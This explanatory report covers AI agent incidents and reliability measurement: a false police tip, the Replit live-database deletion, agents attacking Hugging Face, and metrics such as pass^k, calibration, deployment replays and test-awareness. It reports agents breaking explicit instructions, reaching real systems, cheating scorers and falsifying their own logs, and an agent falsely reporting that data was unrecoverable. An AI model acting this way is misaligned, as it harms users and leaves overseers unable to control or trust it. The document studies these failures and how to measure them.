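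The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A filter treated the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. That is plausible, since the model had nothing obvious to gain from deceiving the police, but a detective who received the tip would have wasted just as much time on it as if the deception had been deliberate.

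*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that a Claude agent also submitted a federal government form after being explicitly told not to. A rule against submitting forms might have prevented the false tip, but an explicit prohibition did not prevent this second submission.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. For example, during a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 found a way to query a state agency's database without paying the fee. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although the consequences were far smaller. The police tip fits this description less well, because nothing seems to have blocked the model's task.

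The best-known case outside a developer's own tests happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create programs by describing what they want. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

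The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.

### Separating the faults

| Incident | Objective | Model | Scaffold | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Many tasks seemed impossible, with no safe way to stop | Agents looked for ways to cheat and followed each other's goals | OpenAI left out its usual safeguards and did not monitor the agents' reasoning | A shared service gave agents a route to each other and the internet |
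| False police tip | The task was to do almost anything on a random page | The model invented a witness's memory | The instructions did not rule out forms, and monitoring missed the tip for 72 days | The model could submit real forms |
| Federal form | Not public | The model broke an explicit instruction | Nothing enforced the instruction | The model could submit a real form |
| Replit | No obvious fault | The agent broke an explicit instruction and gave a false report | The ban on changes existed only as text | The agent could delete live data |

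In all four cases, tighter permissions could have prevented the harm even if the model had behaved just as badly. Replit's separation of databases works this way, as does Anthropic's decision to turn off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. However, permissions can't prevent every harm, because an agent that books appointments has to be able to submit some forms, and it may submit the wrong one.

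According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, Anthropic thinks that clearer tasks, with stated targets, permitted actions and network limits, might also have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic says it also relies on training and classifiers because users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Its new tools blocked every case in the report in tests, but the company already knew those cases, so this is weak evidence about how well the tools would handle unfamiliar ones.

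### "Went rogue" or "did what the objective asked"

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports a disagreement about how to describe such incidents. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She thinks the phrase "going rogue" can obscure the decisions of the people who set up the tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes that their operators had not authorised. The essay *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise argues that people miss the point when they play down the attack as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue".

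Several facts support Mitchell's view. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, removed safeguards and given them tasks that might be impossible. The reviewers found no sign that the agents attacked Hugging Face for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. Even the agents that gathered passwords and access for the group were mostly helping the group fool the scorer.

Other facts are hard to reconcile with the view that the agents simply did what the objective asked:

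- One agent wrote that its instructions covered the assigned target and "not external HF". It paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".
- Some agents read the board and refused to take part, one of them writing "clearly unethical. We won't." The benchmark alone therefore didn't determine what an agent would do.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this.

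OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, so outsiders can't check what it said about other companies' systems.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute weaken the case that impossible tasks cause this behaviour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of a hacking test. Most of these actions came from runs of Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters, and had misconfigured some of the prompts. But in some runs, the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

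Anthropic changed its description of some earlier incidents after a closer investigation. In July it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic called the cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

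Its investigators then restarted the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the edits made it clearer that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In September, Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what the model wrote.

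The phrases "did what the objective asked" and "went rogue" both combine the question of whether anybody authorised an action with the question of whether the agent had a purpose of its own. Nobody authorised the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents' purpose came mostly from the benchmark. The first phrase is misleading because it makes the attack sound authorised, and the second because it suggests an independent purpose. For the false tip and the Replit deletion, it is clearer to say what the agent did and what its instructions were.

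Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the test incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, earlier Anthropic and Meta tests were connected to the internet by accident, and the institute connected its agents on purpose. The tests were alike, he says, in that nobody was monitoring them properly.

### How incidents reach the databases

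The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports that people submit and editors organise. Its *Incident 1604* combines twelve articles and company statements about the attack on Hugging Face. The editor inferred the date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account. The database lists later cases with the same causes, harms and system as "variants" of the first, not as separate incidents.

The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents from news sources. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* labels both its summary and its reasoning as AI-generated. It classifies the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is debatable for a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Entries can also preserve an early, incomplete explanation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*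 (2026) attributes earlier break-ins by Anthropic's models to misconfigured test environments and omits the faults in the models that Anthropic described later that month.

The number of entries in such a database is roughly

runs × rate of incidents × share noticed × share made public.

Suppose agents complete a million runs in a year and cause an incident in 1 of every 10,000. If their operators notice 10 percent of the incidents and 20 percent of those become public, the database gains two entries. If the number of runs and the share noticed both triple the next year, it gains 18, even though the agents are no more likely to cause an incident than before. (An attack by 700 agents and a single false tip also count as one incident each.)

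Disclosure can take months even when the victim is a government. Cross reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health statistics portal in June 2026, and that OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly rebuked the company, which apologised.

Developers can calculate how often an incident occurs in their own runs, but the rate depends on which runs they include. Anthropic eventually identified four break-in incidents involving seven runs. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found six of those runs, or 1 in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found all seven, or about 1 in 69 million. The first rate is more useful to someone planning a hacking test. The second is much lower partly because the later search included huge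 numbers of transcripts in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible.

### What investigators need

Public databases rarely hold the records needed to explain an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. They divide the causes into three groups:

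- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next, such as training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** occur when the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out an action wrongly. The term describes visible behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

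In the police case, for instance, the vague task and the live form were contextual factors, and submitting an invented memory was a poor choice. Training may have made that choice more likely, but outsiders don't have the records they would need to check this.

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of record that investigators need. Each would help to answer an open question about these incidents:

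| Records | What they include | Question they could help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, material the agent read, written reasoning, actions, times | Did OpenAI's prompt limit the agents to their assigned targets? |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, training and change records, settings, a way to rerun the system | Did a change in training make the research model more likely to probe its surroundings? |
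| Tool details | Version, permitted actions, access rights, errors, the tool's state before and after | Could Replit's agent tell the live database from a test copy? |

Many of these records contain private or commercially sensitive material, so Ezell and colleagues recommend publishing redacted logs and keeping complete ones for investigators. They suggest a default retention period that companies can extend, and mention that Anthropic normally keeps users' inputs and outputs for 30 days. If Anthropic had applied that limit to its internal tests, it would have deleted the record of the false police tip six weeks before discovering the problem.

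Many companies may not have complete records. According to Cross, only 12.5 percent of organisations in a survey by Salt Security, which sells security products, could consistently trace an agent's activity from the first instruction to the final output.

Investigators also need logs that the agent can't alter. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face developed ways to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found false records of some actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, though the falsification was small in scale.

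The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, these reports would also include the chain of events and an analysis of the root causes. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper, the EU had not yet explained how to do such an analysis or what information it should use.

Investigators with access to the model can test an explanation by recreating the incident. Anthropic built a simulation of the case in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are percentages of all runs, including those in which nothing went wrong, which a count of public incidents would leave out.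 But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave differently with a real target. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a similar test on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the company has deactivated it and restricted access.

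## Measuring reliability before and during deployment

Anthropic simulated the malicious upload and obtained a failure rate for Claude Mythos 5 only after the model had done the harm. Someone deciding whether to release an agent needs such a rate in advance. Most benchmarks instead run each task once and report the average success rate, which can hide large differences between agents.

### Two agents that score 80 percent

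Suppose two customer-service agents both score 80 percent on the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and always fails the other two. Agent B solves each of the ten tasks 80 percent of the time. A company could give the two tasks A fails to a person and leave the rest to A. It couldn't do this with B, because B may fail any of the ten.

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. Suppose agent A always succeeds on eight of ten tasks and always fails on the other two, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task. A's pass^5 is 0.80, and B's is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

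Many benchmarks report the similarly named pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. B looks better by this measure, with a pass@5 of more than 0.999 against 0.80 for A. Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, but pass^k is the better guide for an agent that issues refunds, because every attempt takes effect.

Another measure, outcome consistency, ignores whether the agent tends to succeed and asks only whether it keeps getting the same result. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

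(2p − 1)².

This is 1 for a task the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for a task it solves half the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | over 0.999 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

### Twelve metrics

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups under four dimensions. The dimensions come from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have long had to certify that equipment is safe.

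| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail |
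| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to each actual outcome |
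| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Each robustness metric is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. For example, if rewording an agent's instructions lowers its accuracy from 80 to 72 percent, the agent scores 0.90.

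Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that solves 70 percent of its tasks and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are no help in deciding which answers to check. The Brier score depends on both. If c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

1 − average of (c − y)².

A confidence of 90 percent costs the agent 0.01 on a task it solves and 0.81 on one it fails.

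The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety has a separate score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity).

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because the worst violations are rare, and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other dimensions and commits a serious violation in one task out of 100. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85. An agent with minor violations in four tasks out of 100 also gets a safety score of 0.99, so a company should look at the serious violations themselves.

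### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

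Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. They also gave each task five reworded prompts, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed names and formats in the tools and data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then checked the trajectories for broken rules.

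Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose steadily. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The individual metrics were less uniform:

- Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models, so they had a better idea of how often they would fail but not of when.
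- Outcome consistency remained low. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to do a task.
- Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, yet several lost accuracy on GAIA when the researchers merely reworded the question.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

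Wording matters less for an airline agent than for one on GAIA, perhaps because the airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often does no harm. On GAIA, a slight misreading can send the agent on an entirely different web search.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes reliability scores. In late November 2026, the newest models it covered were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It did not yet cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

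The tracker also explains two corrections, one of them to the formula for outcome consistency. The original formula gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as a near-even split. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores of 30 to 75 percent. The tracker's corrected scores range from 55 to 87 percent, though for a somewhat different set of models.

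The other correction concerned cheating. Agents could open a file that contained the GAIA answers, and some attachment paths included the benchmark's name. Agents often went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team has blocked these ways of cheating, but a reliability test evidently needs the same protection against reward hacking as any other benchmark.

### Limits and objections

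The overall score is the weakest part of the evidence. In the tracker's table, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The narrower range doesn't mean that reliability hardly differs between agents, because the scales work differently. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen, presumably because it fails so many tasks every time. Many agents' robustness scores are already close to the maximum.

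Predictability has the opposite problem, because it can rise with accuracy alone. An agent that always reports its true average success rate gets a Brier score of 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90 percent of the time, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. The findings on individual metrics are therefore more trustworthy than the overall trend.

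Using only five runs per task also inflates measured outcome consistency, because so few runs often agree by chance. Agent B's true consistency is 0.36, but its measured score would average about 0.49. This affects every model in the study, so it matters more for the absolute scores than for comparisons between models.

Rabanser and colleagues list further limits of their study. They used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and did not test deliberate attacks. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes, and running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They suggest in hindsight that their metrics could have given early warning of incidents such as the Replit database deletion, but they did not test Replit's agent.

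Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement unless accuracy is nearly perfect, in reply to the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. With an average success rate of 80 percent, an agent's outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99 percent it must be at least 0.96, so there is little left to measure. In their blog post, they estimate that unattended agents in high-stakes work would need between 99.9 and 99.999 percent accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for it. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear because they think going from 90 to 99 percent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9.

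Another objection is that some of these properties are undesirable for some tasks. Someone who asks for story ideas, for example, doesn't want the same ones every time. The researchers accept this and suggest that users drop or reweight metrics to suit the job. This is sensible, but it means no single reliability score can rank agents for every purpose.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't estimate this probability for agents, arguing that nobody has yet settled what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions agents will meet. A developer with records of real use can get closer to estimating the probability.

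### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, they run the same checks on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

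The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had changed the method after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the replays were correct 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the older tests. The older tests use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and such prompts are a poor sample of ordinary use.

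Overall, however, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Many rates had hardly changed. Of the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays forecast eight more accurately than that assumption did.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and they may be able to fix these differences. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

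Replays are harder for agents, whose actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original trajectory, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

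The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. A language model judge saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for real 11.6 percent of the time without the extra material and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, the latter being about what guessing would produce. The judge may have missed flaws that another model would notice. More reassuringly, replaying sessions with the model that had originally produced them gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

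Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried making forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on chat models, but nobody has shown that public data would work as well for agents.

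### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. It can also make a model look worse. Anthropic's newer models, for instance, took harmful actions in the simulated upload only after stating that it was a simulation.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested by showing complete trajectories to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each was a test. The copy classified at least 98.9 percent of the trajectories from every group of traditional tests as tests, along with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or doing homework.

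This shows that the tests are recognisable, but it doesn't show whether a model thinks about being tested while it works. To measure how often it does, the researchers searched the model's written reasoning. The model explicitly considered that it was in an alignment test in 1.2 percent of cases in one group of such tests and 26.8 percent in another, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations on every measure. Replays therefore seem to avoid most of the problem, at least for a model that writes down its suspicions.

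### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a busy service could reach ten million conversations quickly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller test.

A model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that produced a safe answer in a test may still have a one in a hundred chance of producing a harmful one, or a one in a billion chance. This chance is the request's elicitation probability. A test that records only "safe" doesn't distinguish between these two cases, although the first is far more worrying.

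The forecast uses the requests with the highest probabilities. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent, from −8 to −4. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1 percent, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a probability of 10 percent. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor, which is one half in this example. It estimates that factor from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

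The researchers could work with such tiny probabilities because they mostly calculated the chance of one specific harmful text directly from the model's word probabilities. In one set of forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions, they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000 requests. Of these forecasts, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of misuse, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and 34 percent underestimated the risk.

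Jones and colleagues also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under thousands of different system prompts. In this test, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.05. They acknowledge that a model's choices in a quiz may not predict what an agent does with real tools.

An error of a factor of ten is large for a company estimating its costs, but the forecast is still a useful warning to one that would otherwise assume the risk was zero. The method's main weakness is that it requires test requests to come from the same distribution as real ones, which can change after deployment. Attackers change their requests when the old ones fail, and users find new uses for a better model. The researchers also tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, since checking larger increases would have required millions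 of requests.

### Task length at 50 and 80 percent success

METR's time horizons show how much the required success rate matters. METR runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from how long the task takes a person. The usual horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent, but METR also reports the length for 80 percent.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50 percent success rate and 25 minutes for 80 percent, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent shortened the horizon by a factor of more than five. Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this figure is only an illustration. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result, according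 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The 80 percent horizon is also read from the curve rather than measured separately. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, better results on long tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon even if the agent has got no worse at short ones (METR, 2026).

Agents with the same 50 percent success rate can also behave very differently. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 would be about 0.34 if it solved the mixed tasks half the time, compared with less than 0.02 if it had a 50 percent chance on every task. GPT-5 was therefore much more like agent A than one would guess from its average.

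Horizons have since grown a great deal. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth hardly changed.

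Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an update in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for employees. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that an agent will be reliable on work that needs judgement.

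### Testing again after a change

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. The evidence expires when the model, the prompt, the tools or the documents the agent consults change in a way that matters. They recommend recording each change and retesting whatever it may have affected.

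The school-bus fault in Waymo's cars showed that it can be hard to tell what a change affects. A safe policy is to repeat a fixed set of important tests after every change, however unrelated it seems. This can require many test runs. A developer that released a version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, and ran 300 tests on each would need 1,440 runs a day.

An agent that saves notes or writes its own tools can change without a new release. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change an agent makes to itself as a new version and test it as one. That would be impractical for an agent that writes a note after every task, so regular checks, like those that revealed the shift in Shao's refund agent, are a more realistic minimum.

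Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within the life of one ChatGPT model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the system prompt, and some may have come from changes in what people asked. A rate measured in the first week of deployment may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the tenth week.

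Failures during deployment can supply better tests for the next version. After a long-running model caused incidents inside the company, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and built tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour when it redeployed the model. Such tests need regular additions because they cover only failures that somebody has already noticed.

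### A release decision

Suppose a company wants to let an agent handle refunds without supervision. It picks 300 past requests at random, runs the agent once on each, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, it can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1 percent. The company expects 100,000 requests a year, so a 1 percent failure rate would mean 1,000 failures. The true number is probably smaller, but the test cannot rule out 1,000.

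The test would also probably miss a much rarer fault. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests would have a 97 percent chance of passing all 300 tests, and would then fail about ten times a year in deployment.

The result also depends on how the company ran the test:

| Evidence | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures to expect in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different requests, no failures | 1% | 1,000 |
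| 300 different requests, one failure | 1.6% | 1,600 |
| 300 different requests, no failures found, but the checker misses half of them | 2% | 2,000 |
| 60 requests with five runs each, no failures, and an agent that always repeats its result | 5% | 5,000 |
| 30,000 different requests, no failures | 0.01% | 10 |

The row with 60 requests also represents 300 clean runs. But if the agent always gets the same result on the same request, the four extra runs of each request add no information, and the company has tested only 60 cases. Repeated runs are useful for measuring consistency, but the company needs to test different requests to estimate how often the agent will fail on new ones.

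Whether 1,000 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. If each one is a refund that is $20 too high, the company loses $20,000, which may be less than it saves by using the agent. If each one exposes another customer's address, the company should not release the agent on this evidence.

The company could instead begin by having a person approve every refund. After 3,000 approved requests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate would be 0.1 percent, or 100 failures in 100,000 requests. This works only if the approver really checks each refund and the requests stay similar. If the company then switches to a new model, it has to decide how much of that record still applies.

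### Reliable pursuit of the wrong objective

All of these calculations depend on what the company counts as a failure. Suppose it counts a run as successful when the customer gives a high rating, and the agent has learned to refund everyone who asks. The agent passes all 300 tests, so its pass^5 and outcome consistency are both 1. It still passes when the request is reworded, because it refunds the customer anyway. If it reports complete confidence that the customer will be pleased, its Brier score is also 1.

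The agent's scores are high because the metrics compare its behaviour with the company's measure of success, which is a proxy. In the terms of Hägele and colleagues, the agent's error is all bias and no variance. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what the user wants.

The compliance metric might detect this agent's behaviour, but only if someone has written a rule against unjustified refunds and the judge can identify them. Repeating the same 300 tests would not help. The company would have to check a sample of the refunds against its own policy and the customers' orders, without looking at the ratings.
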